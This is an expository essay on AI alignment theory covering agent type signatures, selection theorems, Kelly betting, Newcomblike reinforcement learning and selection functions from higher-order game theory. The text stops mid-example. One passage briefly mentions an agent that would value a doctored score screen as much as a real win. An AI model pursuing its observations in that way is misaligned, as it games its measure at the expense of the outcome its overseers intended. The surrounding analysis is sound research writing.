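# Agent type signatures and the selection theorems meant to establish them

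## What is the type signature of an agent?

An agent, as the term is used in artificial intelligence, economics and parts of biology, is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in a way that tends towards some end. Researchers have applied the word to people, firms, chess programs and bacteria. An agent's type signature states what parts it has, what passes between those parts and the outside world, and how the parts relate to the cells, circuits or code underneath. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend), put the question in this form in *Selection Theorems* in September 2021. He proposed answering it by looking for theorems about which type signatures are favoured by processes such as evolution, machine-learning training or market competition.

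The phrase "type signature" comes from programming. A function's type signature gives what the function takes in and what it returns, so A → B means "takes a thing of type A, returns a thing of type B". *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an introduction to Wentworth's idea, gives the example of "add 1" and "multiply by 2", which both have the signature number → number. The signature doesn't specify which of the two functions it describes or how a machine computes it, but it does determine whether one function's output can serve as another's input. The same introduction describes a floor-mopping robot whose decision-making part outputs English sentences such as "pick up mop", but the robot needs motor commands to move, so it stands beside the mop repeating itself.

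Another robot in the same piece polishes a floor, then ranks the bare floor higher, strips the polish, and repeats this indefinitely. In a comment, Wentworth suggested that this robot might differ in type from a working one. A working robot probably has a goal that assigns a real number to each state of the room, and it acts to raise that number. The stuck robot may instead have a rule that maps each state directly to the next state it prefers. Such a rule can map "polished" to "bare" and "bare" back to "polished". This loop is impossible with real numbers because every step has to raise the number, so the starting state would need a number higher than its own.

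### Policies, environments and world models

Seen only from outside, an agent is a policy, which is a rule, possibly a random one, that turns what the system has observed into actions. The policy operates in an environment, which consists of a set of states, a set of available actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), each giving the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. Each state describes the machine's condition and the robot's position. Turning a bolt is an action, and the chance that the bolt comes loose, say 0.9, is a transition probability. "Attempt the repair if the fault is simple, otherwise fetch the engineer" is a policy.

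A world model is anything that determines, at least approximately, what will follow from each available action. Richens and colleagues define it precisely as an estimate of the transition probabilities with error at most ε. A robot that estimates its chance of loosening the bolt at 0.85 is off by 0.05 on that transition. A representation of only the current state of the robot and the machine would not count, though some researchers use "world model" for that.

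A utility function attaches a number to each outcome, higher for better: say 1 if the machine runs or the engineer knows about the fault, and 0 otherwise. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible policy. Richens and colleagues measure it as a fraction δ of the best achievable chance of success, so that a policy π meets the bound when

P(success | π) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest P(success) that any policy achieves.

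If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and the robot succeeds 60% of the time, δ is 0.25.

### Representation, interfaces, embedding

Every policy has the type observations → actions, and so does anything else with a sensor and a switch. Wentworth wanted more detail, so he split the type signature into three questions. The first, *representation*, is what the agent's high-level parts are and what data structure could stand for each. The second, *interfaces*, is what inputs and outputs those parts exchange with each other and with the environment. The third, *embedding*, is how this abstract description relates to the low-level system that runs it.

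The one familiar agent for which all three have answers is the Bayesian expected-utility maximiser, the standard agent of decision theory. Suppose a ticket costs 4 and pays 10 if it rains, and let utility simply be money. A bettor who gives rain a probability of 0.3 expects a payout of 3 and refuses the ticket. Then dark clouds appear. If such clouds come before 70% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, Bayes' rule raises the probability of rain to

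(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.6.

The expected payout is now 6, and the bettor buys.

The representation here is a probability distribution and a utility function. For the interfaces, both take the outcomes of bets as inputs, observations update the distribution, and the output is the action with the highest expected utility, Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome). This description gives little detail about embedding. The bettor interacts with the environment only through the bets on offer, and the distribution and utility function relate to the bettor's brain by what Wentworth calls behavioural equivalence, meaning that the bettor acts as someone with those numbers would. The description doesn't cover whether anything in the brain represents 0.6.

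Nobody can give even this much for most real systems, and Wentworth's post is largely a list of what is missing. Does the system have a world model at all? If it does, is a probability distribution the right data structure for it, and which physical things do its variables correspond to? Does the system search inside its model or directly in the world? A chess program searches inside a model when it tries out moves on an internal board. A person who tries every key on a ring until the door opens is searching in the world. The type of the whole agent is also an open question. One candidate is (A → B) → A, a function that takes a model of what actions lead to and returns an action.

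The inputs of a goal are harder than they look. Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, draw a boundary between agent and environment and place four kinds of object around it, with four functions to carry one turn of the loop:

- *observe* turns the state of the environment into an observation;
- *orient* turns that observation, with the old internal state, into a new internal state;
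- *decide* turns the internal state into an action;
- *execute* turns the action and the state of the environment into the environment's next state.

A utility function could take any of the four kinds of object as its input. The paperclip maximiser has a utility function over environmental states. A video-game player that values the score on the screen has one over observations, so it would value a doctored screen as much as a real win showing the same score. Xu and Hubinger add a "happiness bot" that values only its own internal state, and a "twitch-bot" whose utility is 1 for twitching and 0 for anything else. A goal can also combine inputs. For example, a utilitarian who refuses on principle to lie has a goal over both states and actions.

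Human values may need yet another kind of input. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that they are functions of latent variables, the things a world model infers rather than senses, such as trees, cars and the happiness of other people. A person wants a stranger to actually be happy, not just look happy, so the input is not the person's own estimate of that happiness. It is not a complete physical state of the world either, because people had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields. A person may also care about the happiness of ghosts, in which case the variable corresponds to nothing outside the model.

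The data structure for goals is no more settled. *On Goal-Models* drops utility functions and proposes that a goal is the same type of thing as a world model, but represents how the agent wants the world to be. It acknowledges having no account of what a world model is, either. *an informal definition of goals for embedded agents* starts from the agent's model of itself and identifies goals with events that the model marks as likely only if the agent acts to make them happen. For example, I expect to be on the nine o'clock train, but only because I intend to get up. Both proposals are sketches without theorems.

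Embedding calls the boundary between agent and environment into question. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, object that traditional models treat an agent as though it acted on its environment from outside, through a known function from actions to results. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world, and it has to reason about itself as a physical object. In AI systems, the boundary is hard to draw even for practical purposes. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes language-model agents as a learned core connected through a symbolic interface to an engineered runtime (the surrounding software), with some of the state that controls behaviour kept outside the core. Anyone who asks what such an agent's goal is first has to specify whether they mean the network alone or the network together with its software.

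### Representable, recoverable, implemented

A claim that a system has a goal or a world model can have three strengths. The goal or model is *representable* if the system's behaviour fits a description that includes it, *recoverable* if one can compute it from the behaviour, and *implemented* if it exists as a component inside the system. The three properties differ even for a thermostat that switches a heater on below 20°C and off at 20°C or above.

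It is easy to represent a system as an agent. The thermostat's behaviour fits that of an agent whose utility peaks at 20°C and in whose world model the heater warms the room. It also fits a utility function that gives 1 to whichever switch position the thermostat in fact takes and 0 to the other. Xu and Hubinger use this construction to show that two agents can behave identically and differ in mechanism. A utility function equal to zero everywhere fits as well, since all actions then tie for best, as a commenter on *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* noticed.

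Recovery takes more. Watching the thermostat's switch over a range of temperatures reveals the number 20 but not a world model. The same thermostat with the same policy could hang in a draughty barn or a small flat, so its switching doesn't reveal how fast the heater warms the room. Even reading 20 as a target requires outside knowledge, because the same switch wired to a cooler would drive a cold room further from 20. Recovering one part generally requires knowing the others, and Richens and colleagues set out three cases. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals, derives a goal from a policy and a world model. The theorem by Richens and colleagues derives a world model from a policy and its goals, for agents far more versatile than a thermostat.

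One has to open the thermostat's case to learn what it implements. If a memory cell holds the number 20 and a circuit compares the reading with it, the set point is implemented, and overwriting the cell with 22 will change when the heater comes on. Another thermostat could switch at the same moments without such a cell, by looking up each reading in a table of "on" and "off" entries. Neither device implements a world model, but a thermostat would if it stored how fast the room warms and used that rate to predict the temperature over the next hour under each heater setting.

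Implementation doesn't quite entail the other two claims, because a system can have a part that its behaviour does not determine. *The Pointers Problem* considers an ideal utility maximiser, which has a utility function by stipulation, and supposes that it cares about people whom none of its choices will ever affect. No record of its choices can show how much it values those people.

### The bacterium and the rock

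Wentworth's favourite test case is *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that swims towards sugar. He explains how it does this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). A molecule on the cell's surface gains phosphate groups when the cell senses sugar and loses them at a steady rate. A slower adjustment returns the number of phosphate groups to its baseline if the sugar concentration stays level, so the number tracks whether the concentration is rising or falling. The bacterium keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and when it falls, the bacterium stops, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction. If a sugar cube is dropped into a tray of these cells, they soon converge on it.

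Biologists describe this as gathering information, keeping an internal model and making decisions. Wentworth points out that their mathematical models are dynamical systems with a few feedback loops, and contain nothing labelled "goal" or "belief". An observer could add those labels, but could also add them to a rock, because any behaviour fits some utility function if the observer picks the function afterwards. For example, a rock perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 for lying still.

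Edouard Harris, commenting on Wentworth's *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), asked how economists and AI researchers choose their utility functions. Wentworth replied that some choices of utility function would make the model of an *E. coli* trivial, and that he wanted to know the sense in which the bacterium approximates a Bayesian expected-utility maximiser "and a rock doesn't". He proposed deriving the probabilities and utilities from the trade-offs a system accepts, much as one can infer the market's probabilities for a future share price from the prices of options on the share. This stops the observer from inventing them, but it works less well for a bacterium than for a market, because someone still has to specify what the cell is trading for what.

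A good description of the bacterium should also predict cases nobody has observed yet. "It seeks sugar" predicts that if the sugar cube is moved, the cells will swim to its new location. The rock's utility function predicts nothing beyond what mechanics already does. But the rule "keep swimming while sugar rises" also predicts the cells' new destination without mentioning goals, so passing this test does not show that we need to describe the bacterium as an agent. Wentworth told AXRP that he would expect humans to be closer to an ideal agent than an *E. coli* is, and both to be much closer than a rock. This ordering is plausible, but he had no scale for measuring how close something is to an ideal agent.

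A reviewer commenting on *Selection Theorems* doubted that "agent" is the right category at all. One can describe a calculator as an agent in an environment, but the description doesn't help anyone predict what it will display. The reviewer thought that base large language models, though powerful, also fit the category badly, and preferred to ask what optimisation processes produce in general.

### Why alignment researchers asked

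Wentworth's interest was practical. *The Plan* sets out a route to alignment in which researchers first clear up their confusions about agency and then build an AI that learns human values and optimises for them. The second step requires an answer to a question listed there, "What's the type signature of human values?", because a program that learns has to learn something of a definite kind. *The Pointers Problem* compares the difficulty to teaching a machine to imitate grep, a program that searches text, when the machine has no access to text and no interface for receiving it. If human values are functions of variables in human world models, an AI with a different world model faces the same obstacle.

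The question arises again when *The Plan* asks how to extract the objective that a neural network has learned and compare it with the objective its designers trained it on. The comparison assumes that both are the same kind of thing, but nobody had shown that a network's learned objective, if it has one, is a function from outcomes to numbers.

*We are confused about agency* disputes the word "confused", which suggests that people lack even the concepts to begin talking about agency. The paper calls this an overstatement and puts the chance that it is simply incorrect at about 65%. That may well be fair as a judgment of the field's general knowledge, but it doesn't help much with a particular network. A researcher who searches a network for a utility function and finds nothing cannot yet tell whether it has no goal or has a goal of some other type.

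## What does a selection theorem claim, and what does it assume?

Organisms that stay fixed in one place don't usually develop brains. *Selection Theorems* mentions this as an observation that someone might turn into a theorem. The theorem would need a selection pressure, the measure that determines which systems survive, which here is reproductive success. It would need an environment class, the range of surroundings over which the claim holds, perhaps any sea floor where food drifts past. It would also need a structural conclusion about the survivors, which here is that they have no brain. The theorem would assume part of the type signature from the start, because an organism that stays in one place has no output that moves it elsewhere.

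Wentworth's definition is otherwise loose. A selection theorem can state a property of optimal systems, or of most optimal systems, and leave the reader to supply the selection process that produces them. It can also cover only part of the type signature. Most existing theorems assume some parts, often implicitly, and derive others.

Five results show how much the ingredients vary. Coherence theorems derive a probability distribution and a utility function from the premise that a strategy is non-dominated, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. The Kelly criterion is a rule for how much to stake on a repeated bet. Wentworth's Gooder Regulator Theorem concerns what a system must retain from its data before it learns its task. The theorem by Richens and colleagues is about world models. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes up Wentworth's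 programme and derives requirements on prediction and memory from an agent's average performance.

| Result | Selection pressure | Environment class | Assumed at the start | Structural conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence theorems | Being non-dominated | Choices among bets, usually with a money-like resource | The agent meets its environment only through the bets | The agent acts as if it maximised expected utility |
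| Kelly criterion | Long-run growth of wealth | Repeated independent bets, with stakes up to the bettor's whole wealth | The agent meets its environment only through the bets | The agent acts as if it maximised expected log wealth |
| Gooder Regulator | A high score from a model that stores little information | Tasks varied enough to make all the relevant information matter | A separate part through which the early data must pass | That part holds the equivalent of a Bayesian probability distribution |
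| Richens and colleagues | Regret of at most δ on every goal up to a given length | Finite and fully observed, with fixed transition probabilities and every state reachable from every other | A deterministic policy that takes a goal as input | Approximate transition probabilities, recoverable from the policy |
| Nayebi | Low average regret on bets about future observations | Finite, with fixed dynamics, fully or partly observed | A policy, possibly random, that takes a goal as input and uses the past only through its memory | A memory that separates pasts calling for opposite confident bets; under full observation, approximate transition probabilities as well |

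The conclusions differ in strength. The first two concern only what is representable. The Gooder Regulator theorem comes closest to describing an implemented part, but it assumes that the part exists and derives only what it contains.

The environment class is one of a theorem's assumptions. The more situations a system has to handle well, the more a theorem can establish about it, but the fewer real systems meet the requirement. Nayebi describes what happens when the class is too limited. If rain follows on 99 of every 100 occasions in a test of weather forecasting, a policy that always bets on rain will have very low regret without telling one kind of day from another. Nayebi therefore requires each answer to be clearly right on some minimum share of the tests, and points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between internal states that its goals never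 test.

### From "dominated" to "selected"

A trader who swaps apples for pears, pears for plums and plums for apples, paying a cent for each swap, ends up with his original apples and three cents less. A second trader who skips these swaps but otherwise behaves identically is always better off. The first trader's strategy is therefore dominated, but it doesn't follow that he will be driven out of the market.

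The better design has to be among the available ones. Anyone can enter a market with any strategy they can write down, but a bacterium can only use strategies that its molecules can carry out. The selection process must also be able to reach the better design from existing ones, which natural selection can only do through intermediate organisms that survive and reproduce. AI developers have more freedom. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that people can rewrite and recombine an artificial agent's software components almost at will, although it identifies gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to improve its score on a training objective, as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems.

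Finally, the selection pressure has to be strong relative to the noise. If luck typically moves the trader's wealth by $1,000 a day in either direction, independently each day, his losses from the circuit will take about three million years to match the typical size of his accumulated luck. Even if the losses mattered sooner, he could still outlast a perfectly coherent trader who forecasts prices badly, provided he forecasts them well himself. The coherent trader's strategy is non-dominated even then, because it would do best if his forecasts were right.

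Financial markets come closer than most systems to meeting all three conditions. In a comment on Wentworth's post about the theorems he expected, Edouard Harris gave two reasons why option prices reveal sensible probabilities. Traders earn more by pricing an option correctly, and those who control most of the money have already been through several rounds of selection for higher returns. Harris also noted that training a neural network is selection without competition between individuals, so this account of markets doesn't apply to it directly.

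Some proofs of selection theorems begin with a selection mechanism, a process such as natural selection or gradient descent. Others begin with a criterion, a condition that selected systems are supposed to meet, such as never accepting a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Every mechanism comes with a criterion, such as fitness or training loss, but not the other way round. Theorists have mostly started from criteria, often by choosing the behaviour they want to derive and then looking for a condition that only this behaviour satisfies. The resulting theorem can correctly identify a condition that would select for the behaviour without showing that any real process imposes that condition.

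Conclusions about internal structure are even harder to prove, because a selection process might always find an ad hoc design that scores well without the structure, such as an enormous table of correct responses. A theorist can reasonably hope to prove only that most of the systems a process selects have the structure. The theorist might argue for this by showing that structured designs are easier to find, or that they outnumber the others. A critic could point to many unstructured designs that the process finds just as easily, or show that the process doesn't draw from the set of designs the theorist counted.

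### The Kelly criterion

With the Kelly criterion, much of the gap disappears, because the pressure in the theorem is the accumulation of wealth itself. Suppose that a bettor can stake any fraction f of her current wealth on each of a series of independent even-money bets, and wins each with probability 0.6. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions, so the average growth of her log wealth per bet is

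g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The maximum is where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. At that stake, log wealth grows by about 0.020 a bet on average, but at a stake of 50% it shrinks by about 0.034 a bet, even though every bet is in her favour. After 100 bets with 60 wins, a bettor who staked 20% each time has about 7.5 times her starting wealth, while one who staked 50% has about a thirtieth of it. By the law of large numbers, average growth approaches g(f) with probability 1 as the number of bets increases, so the 20% bettor eventually overtakes anyone who sticks to a different fraction.

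Maximizing expected wealth leads to a different bet. Each bet multiplies expected wealth by 1 + 0.2f, which is highest when f = 1. A bettor who stakes everything each time has an expected wealth of about 6.2 times her starting amount after ten bets, but her chance of surviving all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. The average comes entirely from the roughly six bettors in a thousand who end up with 1,024 times their starting amount, while the rest end up with nothing.

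The theorem assumes nothing about what the bettor wants. She could stake 20% out of caution or habit, and her wealth would grow just the same. This makes the Kelly criterion unusual among arguments for a particular utility function. It predicts that people who act as if they valued log wealth will end up with most of the money, but it gives no reason to value log wealth.

The prediction depends on how long selection runs. Suppose a fund watches a thousand people who stake everything on each bet and a thousand who stake 20% of their wealth, all betting independently, and hires the richest person after ten rounds. It will almost certainly hire someone who staked everything, since even a 20% bettor who won all ten bets would have only 6.2 times her starting wealth. If the fund waits for twenty rounds, there is about a 96% chance that everyone who staked everything is broke.

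The result also depends on whether members of a lineage share the same luck. Suppose the bettor is replaced by a lineage of a million organisms, each of which stakes everything on its own coin, with winners leaving two offspring and losers none. The next generation has about 1.2 million members. A lineage whose members stake only 20% grows by just 4%, so selection favours staking everything. But if a single coin decides the outcome for all million organisms, the lineage that stakes everything has a 0.6% chance of lasting ten rounds, the same as the lone bettor.

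Recent work on AI uses the version with shared luck. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats the deployed copies of a model family, or the successive versions of an agent, as a lineage whose members all face the same situation in each generation. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models alignment as a service to humans that reduces an AI's replication. Selection in that model favours alignment only if humans direct benefits back to the lineages that provide it. If they do, alignment can persist even when it reduces replication in normal times, because it protects against shocks that hit every copy at once. How far this applies to real systems depends on how correlated their copies' outcomes are. Copies of one AI model share their weights and therefore their faults, but they work for different customers on different tasks, so an analysis that includes only shared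 shocks will overstate the value of caution.

### When learning settles on a worse policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, start from the learning process and work out where it can end up. They study environments in which outcomes depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In one of their examples, careful driving might look clearly best for a self-driving car on a road where nobody knows how it drives. But once other drivers learn that cars of this type are always careful, they start cutting these cars off.

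Newcomb's problem, from which these environments take their name, is a simpler case. An agent faces an opaque box and a transparent one, and can take either the opaque box alone or both. The transparent box always contains a small prize. A predictor who knows the agent's policy has filled the opaque box if it expects the agent to leave the transparent one behind. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, an agent that takes only the opaque box with probability p finds it full with probability p. The small prize is worth 5 and the large one 10, so the expected rewards are

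opaque box only: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is therefore p = 1, which earns 10. But whatever p is, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one.

A value-based learner estimates the reward from each action, updates its estimates from experience and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. In Newcomb's problem, it keeps finding that taking both boxes gives a higher reward than taking one, so it takes both more often, and the predictor fills the opaque box less often. If the learner keeps trying both actions, the only policy it can settle on is to take both boxes every time, for a reward of 5. Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if such a learner converges and its estimates become accurate, it converges to a *ratifiable* policy, meaning that each action the policy takes has the highest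 expected reward given that the agent follows that policy. The optimal policy in Newcomb's problem is not ratifiable.

The result depends on details that a theorem about optimality would leave out. If the learner stops exploring, it can settle on taking one box because it no longer observes the other action's reward. If the predictor instead predicts the agent's actual action with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary one in which rewards depend only on the action.

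Convergence isn't guaranteed either. In another of the problems, Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities and dies if Death has predicted its choice. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to pick each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest can't mix the two equally, so it never settles. A softmax learner picks actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated value. In an asymmetric version where the best policy picks one city two-thirds of the time, it reliably converged to that policy if its randomness decreased slowly enough. But in a three-action problem, under the conditions of a theorem, even softmax learners almost surely fail to converge, because learning pushes the policy away from the only ratifiable one.

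Bell and colleagues think that most real settings are only partly like this, and their analysis doesn't cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. Still, Newcomb's problem shows that a policy can be optimal for a reward without being the one that training on that reward produces, even with unlimited experience and accurate estimates.

### Broad and robust optima

Wentworth predicted early on, in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, that the most important theorems would come from the breadth and robustness of the optima that selection finds, rather than from exact optimality. An optimum is broad if small changes to the system's parameters reduce performance only slightly, so most small mutations to an organism at such an optimum would do little harm. It is robust if the same holds for small changes to the environment.

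Breadth matters because natural selection and gradient descent both search by moving between neighbouring designs. A four-digit combination lock opens at only one setting, and trying a setting with three correct digits gives no sign that it is close. Similarly, natural selection can't reach a very fit organism if all the designs near it are unfit. Robustness matters because selection acts on a finite sample of the environment. An organism suited to last year's exact rainfall may do badly this year, so differences between samples favour designs that tolerate some variation.

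These properties also seem more likely than a high score alone to reveal something about internal structure. Wentworth draws on an informal argument about when a trained system will do its own searching. Suppose a robot has to choose among 1,024 routes through a building. Picking the best one takes ten bits of optimisation, because each bit halves the set of options. If the building never changes, all of this optimisation can happen during training, and the robot can follow a memorised route. If different corridors are blocked each day, a memorised route has to serve for every layout, while a robot that looks at the current layout can choose a route to suit it. A design that keeps performing well as the layout varies may therefore need to search as it runs. Wentworth also suspects that systems at broad optima tend to be made of separate modules, since many changes inside a module don't affect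 the rest of the system.

He presented all this as expectations. How broad an optimum is depends on how the system is parameterized. If you stretch the scale of one parameter, the same optimum looks wider. A theorem about broad optima therefore has to specify which parameters a real process varies, and by how much, which brings back some of the detail about mechanisms that theorems about optimality avoid.

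### Constructor and artifact theorems

DragonGod, the pseudonymous reviewer of *Selection Theorems* who doubted that "agent" was the right category, wanted to leave that detail out. The review proposes replacing agents with artifacts, the products of any optimisation process. A human brain is an artifact of natural selection, and 1.41421356237 is an artifact of Newton's method for approximating the square root of 2. A *constructor theorem* would start from an objective and a space of possible designs, and derive the type of artifact that optimisation produces. An *artifact theorem* would start from a type of artifact and derive the objectives that select for it. For example, the claim that immobile organisms don't develop brains could become a constructor theorem, and the corresponding artifact theorem would describe the ways of life that are necessary or sufficient for a brain to evolve.

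DragonGod's model for both is the mathematics of sorting. Five items have 120 possible orders. Each comparison between two items has two possible results, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 64 orders. Any method that sorts by comparing items therefore needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case, whatever the program or hardware. The review expresses hope for similar guarantees about the safety of AI systems, perhaps ones that become more reliable as optimisation gets stronger.

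The analogy is incomplete because the sorting bound applies to every correct method, however a programmer came up with it, while a constructor theorem has to describe what a process actually arrives at. DragonGod proposes to treat two processes as identical if they have the same objective, the same space of designs and the same optimisation power. Newcomb's problem is a difficult case for this proposal. Bell and colleagues contrast their learners, which assign values to actions, with learners in earlier work that assign values to whole policies. Both kinds pursue reward, but the second kind converges to the best policy it considers, which in Newcomb's problem means taking one box. If the difference is attributed to optimisation power, then measuring that power would require knowing how each kind learns.

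## Can an agent be written as a function from models to actions?

A commuter leaves home at eight because leaving at eight gets her to work on time and leaving at half past doesn't. If a faster train started running, she would leave later. So her action depends on how actions lead to outcomes. In a short post, Scott Garrabrant, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, wrote this dependence as the type *(A → B) → A*, where A is the set of actions and B is the set of outcomes. The map A → B gives the outcome of each action, and the agent is a function that takes such a map and returns an action. Garrabrant called this "the type of agency" and warned that the post would be sloppy and contain type errors.

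Wentworth, who treats the type as the starting point for his own programme, explains that the commuter's departure depends on a model of later events, which she has before she leaves. Her arrival itself does not cause her departure, so there is no loop in which the cause comes after the effect. If her train breaks down at twenty past eight, she will still have left at eight.

A commenter on *(A → B) → A* separates the outcome an agent aims at from the one it gets. An agent k with model f takes the action k(f) and expects the outcome f(k(f)). If the true map is t, the actual outcome is t(k(f)). On the day of the breakdown, f(k(f)) is "on time" but t(k(f)) is "late".

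As Wentworth points out, the type doesn't restrict what kind of thing an action or an outcome is. It has no place for observations or memory, so it doesn't cover how the commuter learned the timetable. Her wish to be punctual is built into the function that turns timetables into departure times, so her goal isn't a separate part of the type. The type also leaves open how such a structure could arise in a physical world made of local causes.

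Garrabrant noticed a further difficulty when two agents face each other. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. The outcome of each player's action depends on what the other does, so each player's action determines the map from actions to outcomes that the other takes as input. If the second player shows heads, the first should show heads, so the second should show tails, so the first should show tails, and so on without end.

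Garrabrant concluded that such a cycle makes sense only if agents are "lossy", meaning that they return the same action for different maps. They must be lossy whenever there is more than one possible outcome, because there are then more maps than actions. With three actions and two outcomes, for example, there are 2³ = 8 maps. A commenter objected that this is nearly trivial, since two different situations can obviously have the same best action. Lossiness also doesn't remove the contradiction in matching pennies, where each player has four possible maps and two actions. Both agents are therefore lossy, but no pair of actions is consistent.

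### Selection functions and quantifiers

Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva had been studying functions of this type since 2010, in work connecting games with mathematical proofs. They called them selection functions, a name unrelated to natural selection. In their notation, X is the set of choices, R is the set of outcomes, and a selection function ε has the type (X → R) → X. In *Higher-Order Game Theory* (2015), Hedges, Oliva and colleagues brought the idea to economics. They call a map p: X → R a *context*. It gives the outcome each of a player's choices would lead to, given the rules and everyone else's choices.

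A selection function has a partner of type (X → R) → R, which takes a context and returns an outcome instead of a choice. This partner is called a quantifier, after "for some" and "for all" in logic, which take a property and return true or false. The standard pair is argmax and max. Suppose that a traveller scores walking at 2, the bus at 5 and a taxi at 4. Then argmax returns the bus, max returns 5, and the two agree because the bus scores 5. In general, a selection function ε *attains* a quantifier φ if, for every context p,

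p(ε(p)) = φ(p).

Every selection function ε attains some quantifier φ, namely the one defined by φ(p) = p(ε(p)). But not every quantifier has a selection function that attains it. Averaging, for example, has the type of a quantifier, but if one choice leads to 0 and the other to 1, the average is ½ and neither choice leads to it. A quantifier can also be easier to know than a selection function that attains it. A commenter on Garrabrant's post gives the example of predicting that Kasparov will win a chess match without knowing how.

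If the taxi also scored 5, argmax would have two equally good answers. Hedges and colleagues therefore let both kinds of function return sets. Writing P(X) for the set of all subsets of X, a selection function becomes (X → R) → P(X), a quantifier becomes (X → R) → P(R), and the attainment condition becomes

if x ∈ ε(p), then p(x) ∈ φ(p).

In words, every acceptable choice leads to an acceptable outcome.

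### Players who don't maximise

Argmax is only one function of this type. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2018) describes a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. From a list priced at 20, 30 and 40, he orders the wine at 30. If the restaurant runs out of the wine at 40, he orders the wine at 20, although the wine at 30 is still available. No fixed ranking of the wines produces both choices. An economist could still find a utility function that depends on the whole list, but this would describe what may be a habit as a calculation.

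The same framework handles incomplete preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B but can't compare C with either. A selection function can return both A and C, because neither is worse than anything else on offer. A utility function would have to give C a number, which would rank it against A and B.

The main example in both papers is a contest with three judges and two contestants, A and B. Each judge votes for one contestant and the majority decides. Judge 1 wants A to win. Judges 2 and 3 don't care who wins, but want to have voted for the winner. Votes and outcomes are both contestants here, so a context p maps {A, B} to itself, and a vote x is for the winner exactly when p(x) = x. Such an x is called a fixed point of p. Hedges and colleagues therefore give judges 2 and 3 the selection function

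fix(p) = the set of all x with p(x) = x, or the whole of X if there are none.

If judges 1 and 2 both vote for A, then A wins whatever judge 3 does, so p(A) = A and p(B) = A. The only fixed point is A, so judge 3 should vote for A. If judges 1 and 2 split their votes, judge 3 decides the contest. Then p(A) = A and p(B) = B, so both votes are fixed points and he is content with either.

A *selection equilibrium* is a set of choices in which each player's choice is acceptable to that player, given the others' choices. The results for the eight possible sets of votes are as follows.

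| Votes of judges 1, 2 and 3 | Winner | Judges who would change their vote |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | A | none |
| AAB | A | 3 |
| ABA | A | 2 |
| ABB | B | none |
| BAA | A | none |
| BAB | B | 1 and 2 |
| BBA | B | 1 and 3 |
| BBB | B | none |

The four equilibria are the cases in which judges 2 and 3 vote the same way. Two of them, BAA and BBB, are implausible because judge 1 votes against his favourite. They count as equilibria because his vote doesn't affect the result.

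One could also test for equilibrium with quantifiers, which check whether each player finds the *outcome* acceptable, but this gives odd results. In AAB, judge 3's only acceptable outcome is a win for A, and A does win, so he passes even though he voted for B. If all three judges want to have backed the winner, all eight sets of votes pass this test, but only AAA and BBB pass the test on votes.

The tests differ because fix distinguishes between choices that lead to the same outcome. Hedges and colleagues call a selection function *closed* if it never distinguishes between such choices. Argmax is closed, and when every player maximises a payoff, both tests pick out the ordinary Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. A list of the outcomes that players like judges 2 and 3 accept leaves out part of their goal.

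Hedges and colleagues present the contest as a case where the players can be described formally but not with a utility function. This is true if an outcome is only the name of the winner. When the other two judges both vote for A, either vote by judge 3 produces the same winner and hence the same utility, yet he wants to vote for A. But if an outcome is the full list of votes, a utility of 1 for voting with the majority and 0 otherwise describes him, and the Nash equilibria are the same four sets of votes. So the example shows that the inputs of the goal matter, as the happiness bot and the twitch-bot also showed, but not that an agent can have a goal that no utility function can describe.

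The remaining argument is from convenience, and I think it's a decent one. An analyst who writes the goal as a utility has to work out who wins under each set of votes before assigning the numbers. With fix, the goal stays the same if the rules change or more judges join. For a judge who wants to be in the minority, whom both papers call a "punk", the analyst only needs the opposite function, which returns the votes with p(x) ≠ x when there are any. With three such judges, the equilibria are the six sets of votes in which one judge differs from the other two.

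### The product of two selection functions

Selection functions can also be combined when players move in turn. Suppose that the first player chooses x from X using ε, and the second sees x and chooses y from Y using δ. Let q(x, y) be the outcome. The product ε ⊗ δ is a single selection function that chooses both moves:

f(x) = δ(y ↦ q(x, y))

a = ε(x ↦ q(x, f(x)))

(ε ⊗ δ)(q) = (a, f(a)).

The arrow ↦ shows what a map does to each input. The first line computes the second player's reply to every possible opening move. The second line gives the first player a context in which those replies are already filled in. The result is the chosen opening move and the reply to it.

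For example, suppose that a newcomer decides whether to enter a market, and the established firm then sets a high or a low price. The payoffs, with the newcomer's first, are

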